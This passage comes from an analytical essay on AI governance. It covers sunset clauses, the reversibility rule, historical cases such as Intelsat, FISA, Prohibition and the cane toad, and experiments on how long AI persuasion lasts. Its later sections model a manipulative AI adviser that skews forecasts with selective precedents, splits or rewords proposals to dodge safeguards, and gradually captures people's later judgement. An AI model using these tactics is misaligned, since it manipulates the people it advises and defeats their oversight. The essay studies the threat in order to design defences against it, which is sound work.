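Madison's strongest objection to Jefferson was that the obstacles that make repeal an unreliable protection against oppression also make renewal an unreliable protection against anarchy. In the parliament above, a good law with an end date also lapses seven times in ten. Madison preferred to infer consent where nobody openly dissents, but he thought Jefferson's principle useful in particular cases and wanted Congress to keep it in mind.

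### Which laws should expire

MacAskill revives Jefferson's proposal in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He suggests every major new law or institution should include a reauthorisation clause, so that it ends after a set time, such as 20 years, unless people renew it. He thinks these clauses suit questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, including what rights to give AI systems, how to use the resources of space, and perhaps how to govern a project to build AGI.

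A sunset clause could also set its limit in computation instead of years. If AI systems could do a decade's worth of thinking in a month, a law with a 20-year term would stand through the equivalent of 2,400 years of thought before anyone had to reconsider it. A computation limit would tie the review to how much thinking had been done. However, whoever controlled the computers could then bring the end date forward or put it off, so a law might need both limits and end at whichever came first.

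An end date helps only if the situation after a law lapses is easier to leave than the situation under it. If a trial of AI rights lapses, the country returns to its earlier law. But MacAskill also suggests that restrictions on the use of space resources could be temporary. When a ban on launching settlement probes lapses, launches that may be impossible to reverse become legal. Those who want to launch would only have to block the renewal, and Jefferson's obstacles would all help them. The reversibility rule therefore favours end dates for changes but opposes them for restrictions on actions that are hard to undo.

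Jefferson's later version of the idea suits binding commitments better. In 1816, according to the Wilson Quarterly, he asked that a constitution give each generation a solemn opportunity to choose its form of government every nineteen or twenty years. A society could similarly schedule regular votes on its ban on probes, and keep the ban if a vote was inconclusive. Later generations would then have regular chances to lift the ban, but it would not lapse just because parliament was deadlocked.

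### Interim agreements and repeated renewals

Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, began under a temporary arrangement that did change. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States and its allies signed interim agreements in 1964. These gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and committed it to renegotiate later. Talks on definitive agreements began in 1969. The new terms took effect in 1973, capping the American share at 40 per cent and taking management of the system away from the American company that had run it.

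The United States tried to prolong the interim terms but eventually gave way. MacAskill and Hadshar report that everyone had expected the US technological lead to shrink, strengthening the Europeans' position in later talks. They note that a country whose AI lead was growing might be less willing to make the same bargain. It would also be stronger at the renegotiation than when it signed, like the leaders in the escape-velocity example.

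Some early choices outlasted the interim agreements. The United States agreed to have less influence later, partly because it wanted control over the first decisions, above all which type of satellite to use. The interim agreements also required the definitive ones to follow the same principles, including a single global system. So a temporary agreement can be easy to replace and still settle matters that carry over to its replacement.

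American surveillance law shows how long a temporary power can last. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a report for Congress, traces three powers that legislators created after the attacks of September 2001. One of them, Section 215, let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an inquiry into terrorism or espionage. Congress first set the powers to expire at the end of 2005, but extended them at least eight times, once for only about a month, before they lapsed on 15 March 2020.

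The end dates had some effect. After newspapers revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting telephone records in bulk, Congress could not agree on a renewal, and the powers lapsed for a day in 2015. The law that restored them also placed new limits on surveillance. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the final lapse happened because legislators could not agree on wider reforms. The House of Representatives had just voted to extend Section 215 for three years, so the lapse was hardly a rejection of the powers themselves. Even after it, the powers still applied to investigations that had begun before the end date.

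Section 702, a related power that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, followed a similar course in 2026. Congress extended it by ten days in April (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), then by 45 days after longer extensions had failed (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). Neither deadline led to the court-approval requirement that reformers wanted for searches of Americans' messages. By June, a dispute over who should run the intelligence agencies had complicated a further renewal, and the power lapsed (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026).

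Little seems to have changed after Section 702 lapsed. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter article that relies on reporting by The Intercept, states that existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. A group that relies on an end date has to check what would continue after that date.

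If a mistaken law has a term of T years, and people renew it with probability r each time, it lasts T / (1 − r) years on average. With a five-year term and a 90 per cent chance of renewal, that is 50 years. A one-year term cuts the average to 10 years, as long as legislators do not start to treat annual renewal as a formality. If a persuasive adviser raises the chance of renewal to 99 per cent, the five-year law lasts 500 years on average. Who decides on renewal, and whose advice they hear, can therefore matter more than the length of the term.

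### Bootstrapping

MacAskill thinks good arrangements could also grow through renewal. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he proposes that society begin with a short period of reflection that the people in charge can extend. Society would work its way towards viatopia, the condition of being well placed to reach one of the best futures. For example, the country leading in AI might pause frontier development for one month as progress accelerates. At the end of the month, its leaders might see that they need another, and then several more.

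A one-month pause is much easier to agree on than one lasting decades, and MacAskill thinks the leading country could pause for a month alone without losing its lead. Those who decide whether to extend it would also know more than people do now and have better AI advice. In his other example, representatives of every country spend a month writing a constitution for a world with AGI. If they are not ready, they adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate. The process would take months or thousands of years, depending on how much reflection people turned out to need.

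As with the leaders' hold on power, a pause's chance of lasting depends on whether the periods lengthen. If leaders extend a one-month pause by a month at a time, with a 90 per cent chance of each extension, it has a 31 per cent chance of lasting a year. If they extend it by two months, then four, then eight, it has a 73 per cent chance of lasting fifteen months, because that takes only three decisions.

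Replies to *Bootstrapping to viatopia* on the Effective Altruism Forum question whether the periods would lengthen. One commenter points out that a ruler wants to keep power throughout, and that having power helps in getting more. During a pause or a convention, the participants' motives are changing, so nothing obviously drives them to extend it. MacAskill has to assume that further reflection is worthwhile and that a little reflection helps people see this. That may be true of thoughtful delegates, but a pause also creates pressure to end it. Rivals catch up month by month, and because development resumes unless the leaders act, losing a single vote on extending the pause would end it.

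Another commenter worries that people who want faster progress might see a short pause as a step toward an indefinite one and refuse even the first month. The commenter still thinks supporters should be honest about that possibility. A firm limit on the number of extensions would reassure opponents, but it would remove the flexibility that makes the proposal attractive.

The commenter who raised the problem of motives also objects that renewing a constitution for a month, then a year, then longer is a gradual slide into lock-in. This objection applies much more strongly to the constitution than to the pause, because a longer pause mainly postpones a choice. A constitution distributes power and property from its first day, people build on what it gives them, and by the tenth renewal the delegates may owe their positions to it.

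Delegates could reduce this risk by judging each renewal by its total effect since the first term. They would treat a constitution entering its tenth one-year term as a ten-year constitution and ask whether people could still regain the abilities they had before the first term. They could also forbid any term longer than the first and leave the most permanent matters, such as the ownership of other star systems, out of every temporary version. These limits would slow the slide toward permanence, but delegates would have to adopt them at the start, while they still had little to lose.

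## Who judges whether a change can be undone

Before a group can apply the reversibility rule, someone has to predict whether people could and would go back if a change turned out to be a mistake. Someone who predicts wrongly may bind a change that people could have undone, or leave unbound one that they could not.

In the charter example, with the delegates 60 per cent sure and delay costing 5, the second mistake costs more. Needlessly binding a charter that people could repeal at no cost loses 5, while freeing a permanent one loses 35. A sorter who cannot tell which kind of charter it is should weigh each loss by its probability, and bind when

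(chance that the charter is permanent) × 35 > (chance that people can repeal it) × 5.

This holds whenever the chance of permanence is above one in eight. If the loss from delay is 20, either mistake loses 20, so the sorter should bind only charters that are more likely than not to be permanent.

The group will also find it easier to learn from its mistakes when it leaves free a change that is hard to undo, because it will eventually notice, though perhaps too late. When it binds a change needlessly, nobody sees how easily people would have gone back, so whoever sorts the changes may never learn that they bind too much.

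### Prohibition and the cane toad

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks from January 1920, and the states ratified its repeal in December 1933. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the amendment, said its repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The ban looked permanent because repeal needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Americans had never repealed an amendment.

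A careful sorter in 1919 would probably have bound Prohibition. Little would have been lost, since Americans later rejected the policy. But the amendment that gave women the vote went through the same procedure in 1920, and binding it for the same reason would have kept millions of women from voting for longer. Repealing Prohibition restored the legal position but did not bring back the people whom poisoned liquor had killed. A sorter would therefore have been right to expect harm that repeal could not undo, though wrong to think repeal impossible.

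Australia made the opposite mistake. In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at Queensland's sugar research bureau, went to Hawaii to collect cane toads, hoping they would eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. By August the bureau had bred them and released 2,400 near Gordonvale. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, nobody had studied what the toads might do to the environment, or even established that they would eat the beetles.

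Another entomologist, Walter Froggatt, warned that the toads could become a serious pest, and in December the federal health authorities banned further releases. According to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, the bureau and the growers then lobbied Queensland's politicians, who pressed the prime minister, Joseph Lyons. He lifted the ban in September 1936, and toads were released across the state's cane regions. They are still spreading west by an estimated 40 to 60 kilometres a year. Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* quotes the Australian government's view that there will probably never be a way to control them nationwide.

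The ban was a binding that lasted nine months. The growers got it lifted by persuading people who wanted the beetles gone, without having to show that anyone could recapture the toads.

### How well people predict what will last

Researchers have hardly tested how well people forecast whether a change can be undone. The best evidence on policies is about how long they last, which at least gives people something to compare their guesses with. *How long do policy changes matter*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, tracks more than 800 American state policies that voters narrowly passed or narrowly rejected since 1900. The results were all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, so the two groups of policies should have been alike in most other ways. A hundred years later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40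 per cent of those that barely failed.

Analysts who advise charitable donors had typically assumed that winning such a vote made a difference for about five years. Freitas-Groff puts the average at a century or more. The gap is weak evidence about anyone's forecasting skill, because he thinks many analysts chose a low number out of caution.

Freitas-Groff found that a policy's apparent importance, measured by a subjective five-point rating of impact and by official cost projections, did not help predict whether it would last. Policies were less likely to last if they directly affected more people or had more news coverage before the vote. His explanation is that people stop thinking about most subjects once the vote is over. He found no evidence that policies win people over.

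For whoever judges reversibility, this means an obscure law may be harder to undo in practice than a famous constitutional amendment. Parliament could repeal the law in an afternoon, but nobody is thinking about it. Some old laws survive because people like them, but voters' current preferences alone would not explain why losing by a point or two a century ago still matters.

The same figures suggest that a needless binding can cause more than a short delay. Many of the narrowly rejected policies passed in the following years or decades, but more than 60 per cent were not in force after a century. A good reform that a group puts off may be forgotten.

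There is less evidence on the accuracy of technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that most studies of accuracy cover only forecasts made three to five years ahead. Forecasts beyond twenty years are so rare that one study discarded them as outliers.

Even poor forecasts can be useful. Imagine 100 charters like the one above, of which 10 are permanent and 90 can be repealed without loss. Freeing all of them loses 10 × 35 = 350, and binding all of them loses 90 × 5 = 450. A sorter who classifies each kind correctly nine times in ten loses 80. One who is right only six times in ten loses 320, still slightly better than not sorting. These totals assume that the sorter's mistakes are random, but the mistakes would not be random if someone with an interest in a charter could influence its classification.

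### Irreparable harm

Judges have to make similar forecasts when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains someone until the court decides the case. Such an order might stop the holder of a disputed painting from selling it abroad before the trial. American courts usually require the plaintiff to show a threat of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not remedy.

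The federal judge Richard Posner wrote the choice as a formula with the same form as the sorter's. In Posner (1986), *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. In that case, a maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, which still held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock. Posner considered the distributor's loss irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid damages. If a rich company had caused the same loss, it might have been reparable. Whether a harm can be undone therefore depends partly on the means of whoever would have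 to undo it.

Posner conceded that judges usually cannot put numbers on these quantities. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls his attempt to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". The objection also has some force against the reversibility rule, since the figures for the charter are invented. But a judge or sorter who refuses to write down numbers still has to decide which mistake would be worse.

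*Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray 2026) argues that judges should rely less on P, their estimate of who will win, when they want to keep options open. Early in a case they have a thin record and tend to give too much weight to their prior views, so this estimate is unreliable. They should look mainly at what each side would lose for good and how much the court can learn before it decides. An order can last a day, a month or a year, and the judge can revise it as evidence arrives. Bray also warns judges against trying to prevent every interim harm.

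This is close to the reasoning behind the reversibility rule, which also avoids judging whether a conclusion is right. A group could copy the short, revisable orders. But a court has a trial ahead, where both sides will present their full case, and a group reflecting with an adviser may never reach an equivalent stage.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) set a higher bar than the charter arithmetic does when it ruled for the Navy in a dispute over sonar training. It held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable injury is likely, not just possible. A sorter who applied this standard would free a charter with a one in five chance of being permanent, although binding it would be better with delay costing 5. The higher bar is easier to defend when delay does a lot of harm, as the Court thought it did for the Navy.

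Lichtman (2007) argues in *Irreparable Benefits* that courts also count irreversible losses from a mistaken ruling but ignore irreversible gains. Whoever judges whether a change can be undone should consider such gains, because the people who would keep them after a reversal have the strongest motive to call the change easy to undo.

### What "irreversible" can mean

Environmental law uses the word "irreversible" without defining it well. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon cannot get the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how narrowly people describe it.

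Sunstein finds two more useful meanings of irreversibility. One is the economists' idea of option value. The other concerns the loss of something unique, such as a species, which people do not value in the way they value money. This second meaning implies no particular policy, but it rules out treating the loss as just another cost.

The reversibility rule rests on the economic meaning, but people will often care about the other meaning. Suppose an adviser recommends that the whole world adopt one language, after linguists have recorded all the others in full. Later people could learn the old languages again, so a sorter who thinks in terms of options might leave the change unbound. To someone who sees a living language as unique, a revival from recordings would not restore what was lost. Sunstein (2018) adds in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders may never know whether a repair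 is good enough.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires U.S. federal agencies to discuss in writing any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, and courts insist that they do so before making the commitments. A group could require a similar statement with every conclusion it plans to act on. The AI adviser would be the obvious choice to write it, but the statement would then be only as reliable as the adviser.

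### When the adviser helps to sort

The adviser can describe a lasting change as a trial. The release of 2,400 cane toads at Gordonvale could have been called a small local experiment, but it introduced a species that could spread across the continent on its own. Setting an end date for the programme would not have removed the toads.

The length of a trial also matters. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which up to two cutoffs separate the inherited starting points that lead a culture to different futures. These cutoffs yield bounds on the duration of a temporary policy. If dependence on an adviser works this way, a trial could run so long that ending it on schedule would not restore people's habit of judging for themselves.

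The adviser can also split a change into parts that each fall below the threshold. Measuring from a fixed baseline reveals this only if the sorter recognises the parts as one change, which may be hard if the adviser suggested them to different committees under different names.

The easiest way for an adviser to get a change released may be to supply the forecast directly. If a charter has a 30 per cent chance of being permanent, the sorter should bind it. An adviser who lowers the sorter's estimate to 10 per cent gets it released, and could do so without saying anything false, by mentioning only the precedents in which people undid the change.

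Human forecasters have the same temptation. *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, which examines the Brexit referendum, models a forecaster who favours one side and must choose between lying to voters and keeping a reputation for honesty. Reputation is a good restraint when events soon expose a false forecast, but a false claim that people can undo a change may go unexposed for decades. According to SBS, researchers published the first survey of the toads' effect on Australian wildlife in 1975, forty years after the release.

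An adviser could also abuse the sorting in the other direction, by persuading the group that a reform the adviser opposed was permanent, so that the rule would bind it. Excluding the adviser from the final decision therefore gives little protection if the adviser still sorts changes by whether they can be undone.

### Three ways of sorting

Instead of leaving its adviser to judge which changes are hard to undo, a group can list the bound categories before it seeks any advice. The list might include constitutional amendments, releases of organisms that reproduce, settlement probes and edits to people's preferences. Nobody then has to predict under pressure whether a change can be undone, and a clever argument about a particular case can't exempt it.

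Mistakes in the list also last until someone revises it. The category "constitutional amendments" covers both votes for women and Prohibition. If Queensland officials had drawn up a list in 1934, they might well have left out imported pest controls, because a South American moth had recently cleared prickly pear from huge areas of the state. An adviser can also word a proposal to avoid a category. If the list includes votes for AI systems, the adviser could propose that every AI system appoint a human proxy.

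A panel of people who have not consulted the adviser could instead judge each proposal as it arrives, as a court does. It could handle cases that no list foresaw, and issue short-term bindings and revise them. But its members may know little about a new technology, and much of their information will come from a proposal that the adviser wrote and witnesses whom the adviser has convinced. Froggatt, who had no AI adviser, forecast correctly and won his ban, but still lost to the growers' lobbying. The panel would do better to ask narrow questions with answers in the historical record, such as who would have to agree to a reversal and how often people have undone something similar.

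The remaining option is to treat every change as hard to undo until some people have adopted it and gone back. Outsiders can then see for themselves whether a reversal worked, instead of relying on the adviser's argument that it would. Some evidence of this kind existed before national Prohibition, because Rhode Island wrote a ban on alcohol into its constitution in 1886 and removed it in 1889. But one small state's repeal is weak evidence about national repeal, which needs the agreement of three-quarters of the states.

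A rehearsal is more informative the more realistic it is. If the sugar bureau had rehearsed inside the enclosure where it bred the toads, it would have recovered every one. Suppose a panel gives a change a 30 per cent chance of being permanent, and reversible changes always pass a rehearsal. If one permanent change in five would also pass, because the rehearsal is too small or too short, a success lowers the chance of permanence to about 8 per cent. With a loss of 5 from delay, the panel should then lift the binding. If half of permanent changes would pass, a success lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent, and the panel should keep the binding.

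Some reversals, such as a return from extinction, cannot be rehearsed. Rehearsals also test whether people can reverse a change better than whether they would choose to, because the participants know from the start that they are supposed to go back. If the change is an edit to someone's preferences, the group would have to wait to see whether that person asks for the old preferences back, and a person whose values the edit had improved would not ask either.

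The table gives a guess at how each method would have handled the two historical cases.

| Way of sorting | Prohibition | Cane toad | How an adviser could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List fixed in advance | Bound, along with votes for women | Probably free, since imported pest controls had a good record | Draft proposals that fall outside the categories |
| Case-by-case judgement without the adviser | Probably bound, since repeal looked impossible | Bound for nine months, then free | Influence the evidence and the people who lobby the panel |
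| Bound until people have rehearsed a reversal | Uncertain, given the repeal in Rhode Island | Bound, if the rehearsal took place in open country | Propose a rehearsal that is too easy |

A group could use all three methods for different parts of the job. The list would cover changes that nobody can rehearse, and other new kinds of change would have to wait for a rehearsal. A panel that had not consulted the adviser would decide whether the rehearsal resembled the full change closely enough, which is an easier question than whether the change is reversible. Many ordinary changes would need no new rehearsal, because people have often undone similar ones. Changing a tax rate is an example, though the panel would still have to check that the new tax did not come with something harder to withdraw.

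## Whether reversibility tracks the risk of manipulation

A group can use a list, a panel or a rehearsal to judge how hard a change would be to undo, but not to find out how it came to favour the change. The reversibility rule therefore protects people from manipulation only if manipulated conclusions are mostly hard to undo, so that the rule binds them, or if people notice and reverse the ones that are easy to undo. The best evidence on the second possibility comes from experiments in which AI systems changed people's views and researchers measured weeks or months later how much of the change remained.

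### How long a changed view lasts

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports on 53 young adults in Hong Kong who rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9. They discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that secretly argued against their first rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

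When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. Their views on how much punishment the acts deserved moved less, and overall that effect had disappeared after two weeks.

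The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and nobody discussed the acts with an impartial partner, so ratings may have become less extreme because participants thought about the acts for five minutes, not because the chatbot persuaded them. Ratings above 5 had also fallen by the follow-up for acts that participants had never discussed, which suggests that some of the shift towards leniency would have happened without the discussions.

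Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the first problem by comparing two chatbots with opposite principles. Their 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences, and two weeks after that judged them alone again. Each chatbot moved people towards its own way of reasoning. Immediately after the discussion, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. By then the participants had seen every dilemma twice before, so some may have remembered their answers.

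Studies with longer follow-ups found more decay. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had AI systems argue with British adults about political issues. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial persuasive effect remained. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook for correcting common myths. The tutor did better at first, but its advantage had shrunk two months later. Both groups still believed fewer myths than people who had received neither.

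The largest comparison of AI with human persuaders also has the longest follow-up. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with a partner, without being told whether it was a human or an AI system. In the first three, the partner argued for one of ten positions on British policy, typically for 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

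The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. Forty-three of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, in which they could study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's.

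In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, though the decay is too large for analysis choices to explain.

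Most of this is reassuring for a rule that leaves beliefs free. If people talk to a persuasive system only once, nearly all of the change in their political views fades without correction.

The fourth experiment shows why the rule treats actions differently. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI system raised it by about 21. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 to divide, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. The charity still had the first donations, so a temporary change of view had caused a lasting transfer.

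Fading is also a flawed safeguard because correct views can fade as well as mistaken ones. The myth tutor corrected errors, and its advantage faded much as the effects of political persuasion did. Persistence does not show that something went wrong either, so a group that distrusted every lasting change could end up distrusting good ones. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI system made people more intellectually humble (roughly, more willing to admit they might be mistaken), with no measurable decline after 14 days.

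### What people notice in ordinary use

While experiments measure a change that the researchers intended, *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude during one week of December 2025. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had AI classifiers read the conversations so that no person had to. They distinguished the potential for harm, such as a user handing over moral judgements to the AI, from harm that had visibly happened.

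Visible harm was rare. In 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720), users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270), they had acted in a way that seemed to go against their own values. The researchers found no case in which the AI had distorted a user's moral judgement.

That zero is weak evidence, as the researchers say. Their method finds a distorted value only if the user recognises it and mentions it in the same conversation. In one cluster of about 50 users who had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs, most went on believing them and did not express regret. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. So a society that relied on complaints to decide which conclusions to reverse would receive the fewest complaints about the most thoroughly manipulated conclusions.

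### What these studies cannot show about stronger advisers

The experiments tested brief conversations between strangers, mostly among people paid to take surveys. The moral experiments also used older models, GPT-4o in one and a 2025-era model from ByteDance in the other. An AI adviser in a long reflection would talk with the same users for years and could plan across thousands of conversations.

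Nobody can extrapolate with confidence from today's models to such an adviser. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because the developer had trained them differently in the final stage. An adviser's persuasiveness may therefore depend more on what its developer rewards than on its size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

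Decay may matter much less if people keep talking to the adviser. Suppose that one conversation moves a view by 10 points and that 80 per cent of any shift survives each week. About 41 per cent is then left after four weeks, which is close to what the 2025 follow-up found. If people talk to the adviser every week and each conversation adds another 10 points, the shift grows until it levels off at 50 points after each conversation and 40 just before the next. Later conversations may well have less effect, however, since people could stop responding to arguments they have heard before. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset in which participants discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks, should help show the early effects, but four weeks is a very short time for reflection.

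### Three quantities

Three quantities determine how much damage a manipulated view does, and the experiments show that they can come apart.

The risk from manipulation depends on three quantities: the chance that a view is the product of manipulation, the harm the view does while people act on it, and how long the view, or whatever people did because of it, goes on having effects. The harm need not depend on how far the view moved. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and found no correlation between how much a combination changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change what they thought, but the worst of the strategies tested for getting them to sign a petition.

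A rough estimate of the damage multiplies the three:

expected damage = chance of manipulation × harm per year × years.

Suppose a group adopts a permanent charter through such a careful process that there is only a 2 per cent chance that manipulation produced it. If a manipulated charter would do 10 units of harm a year for a century, the expected damage is 0.02 × 10 × 100 = 20. Suppose the group also signs an annual contract that makes the adviser's owner the only supplier of school textbooks, with a 50 per cent chance that manipulation produced it. If a manipulated contract would do 5 units of harm a year, and people renew it for twenty years because the textbooks have taught them to like it, the expected damage is 0.5 × 5 × 20 = 50. The rule applies to the charter but probably not to the contract, because an annual contract can be cancelled, even though the contract has the higher expected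 damage.

The rule sorts conclusions mainly by duration. It partly accounts for harm, through the reversal cost, but does not directly account for the chance of manipulation. The table shows how it applies to four conclusions.

| | Easy to undo, so left free | Hard to undo, so bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Reached by sound reasoning** | Funding research on the welfare of wild animals | A constitutional amendment that gives women the vote |
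| **Reached through manipulation** | An annual textbook contract for the adviser's owner | A charter that nobody can amend, drafted to favour the adviser's owner |

The table's columns separate conclusions by how hard they are to undo, which is what the rule tests, and its rows separate them by whether manipulation was involved. The rule gives the right result in the top left and bottom right cells. It delays votes for women, which is a drawback, although people can still adopt the amendment later. It lets the textbook contract go ahead, and whether that matters depends on whether anyone will want to cancel it.

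Defenders of the rule can answer that a careful sorter would have bound the contract, because the sorter must also consider whether people will be willing to reverse a decision. This is right in principle, but the sorter can't foresee that parents will keep renewing the contract out of misplaced loyalty without suspecting that the textbooks manipulate them. That means judging the conclusion itself, which the rule was meant to avoid.

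### An adviser that adapts to the rule

Before anyone adopts the rule, reversibility might be a fairly good guide to manipulation. A manipulative adviser, or its owner, gains most from changes that nobody can undo, so it would recommend them unusually often. Suppose one adviser in ten is manipulative, and permanent changes make up half of a manipulative adviser's recommendations but only a tenth of an honest adviser's. If all advisers make the same number of recommendations, manipulators make 36 per cent of the recommendations for permanent changes and 6 per cent of those for reversible ones.

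Once the rule is in force, permanent recommendations rarely get through, so a manipulative adviser has reason to stop making them. If only one in fifty of its recommendations is now permanent, manipulators make about 2 per cent of the permanent recommendations and 11 per cent of the reversible ones, whereas before the rule the permanent ones were more likely to come from manipulators. People who still treated "easy to undo" as a sign of safety, based on records from before the rule, would be scrutinising the wrong recommendations.

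Binding only what is hard to undo is partly a success, since it is better for a manipulator to work on textbook contracts than on the division of the galaxy. But the decisions left unbound include nearly everything that shapes later judgement, such as what people read, whom they appoint to panels, and how many of them still consult anyone except the adviser. An adviser that wanted a permanent charter could spend the early years shaping people into judges who would approve it, without arguing for the charter itself. When the charter came up and the rule required a delay or an extra vote, the people who waited and voted would already agree with the adviser.

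### The charter with a captured convention

The charter example can show the value of delay in that situation. The delegates are still 60 per cent sure that the charter is right, and it is still worth +100 if it is right and −100 if it is wrong. The loss from repealing a bad charter is k = 10, and the loss from waiting for the truth is d = 5. Let m be the chance that the delegates' later judgement is captured, meaning that they favour the charter whether or not it is right.

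If they adopt the charter now and their judgement stays sound, they repeal it if it is wrong, which is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56. If their judgement is captured, they keep a bad charter, which is worth only 20, the same as a permanent one. Reversible adoption is therefore worth

56(1 − m) + 20m = 56 − 36m.

If they wait and their judgement stays sound, they adopt only a good charter and pay for the delay, which is worth 55. If it is captured, they adopt the charter regardless and have paid for the delay as well, which is worth 15. Waiting is therefore worth

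55(1 − m) + 15m = 55 − 40m.

| Chance of capture (m) | Adopt now, repeal if wrong | Wait, then decide | Adopt permanently now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 55 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 52.4 | 51 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 35 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 23.6 | 19 | 20 |

Capture lowers the value of both reversible adoption and waiting, but waiting loses value faster. Waiting helps only when the delegates' judgement survives, because otherwise they make the same mistake after losing five units to the delay. If m is above 0.875, even adopting a permanent charter today is better than waiting.

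Waiting can help if the delegates spend the delay without the adviser. Suppose this cuts the chance of capture from 0.5 to 0.1. Waiting is then worth 51, against 38 for adopting the charter now and reviewing it under the adviser's influence. If the chance starts at 0.5, waiting is the better choice as long as separation brings it below 0.425.

The reversibility rule would leave this charter free, because its reversal cost of 10 is below the threshold of 12.5 that the rule sets when the delay cost is 5. A sorter who allowed for capture would put the expected loss from a bad charter at 55, halfway between 10 and 100, and bind it. But if binding meant an ordinary waiting period spent with the adviser, the delegates would end up with 35 instead of 38. Who judges the charter later matters more than whether the rule classifies it correctly.

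The formulas make the delegates' position look better than it is in two ways. First, capture does no harm when the charter is right, so m should be the chance of capture when the charter is wrong. This differs from the average chance because an adviser who recommends a bad charter is likely to be the one who captures people's judgement. If capture happens 60 per cent of the time with bad charters and 10 per cent with good ones, the average chance is 30 per cent. Using that average for m puts the value of reversible adoption at about 45, but the correct value, using 60 per cent, is about 34.

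The delegates' confidence may also come from the adviser. If the charter's real chance of being right is 20 per cent and m is 0.5, adopting it reversibly is worth −24 and waiting with the adviser is worth −25, so the delegates would do better to ignore the proposal than to do either. Waiting away from the adviser, with m at 0.1, would still be worth 7.

### Other tests for manipulation

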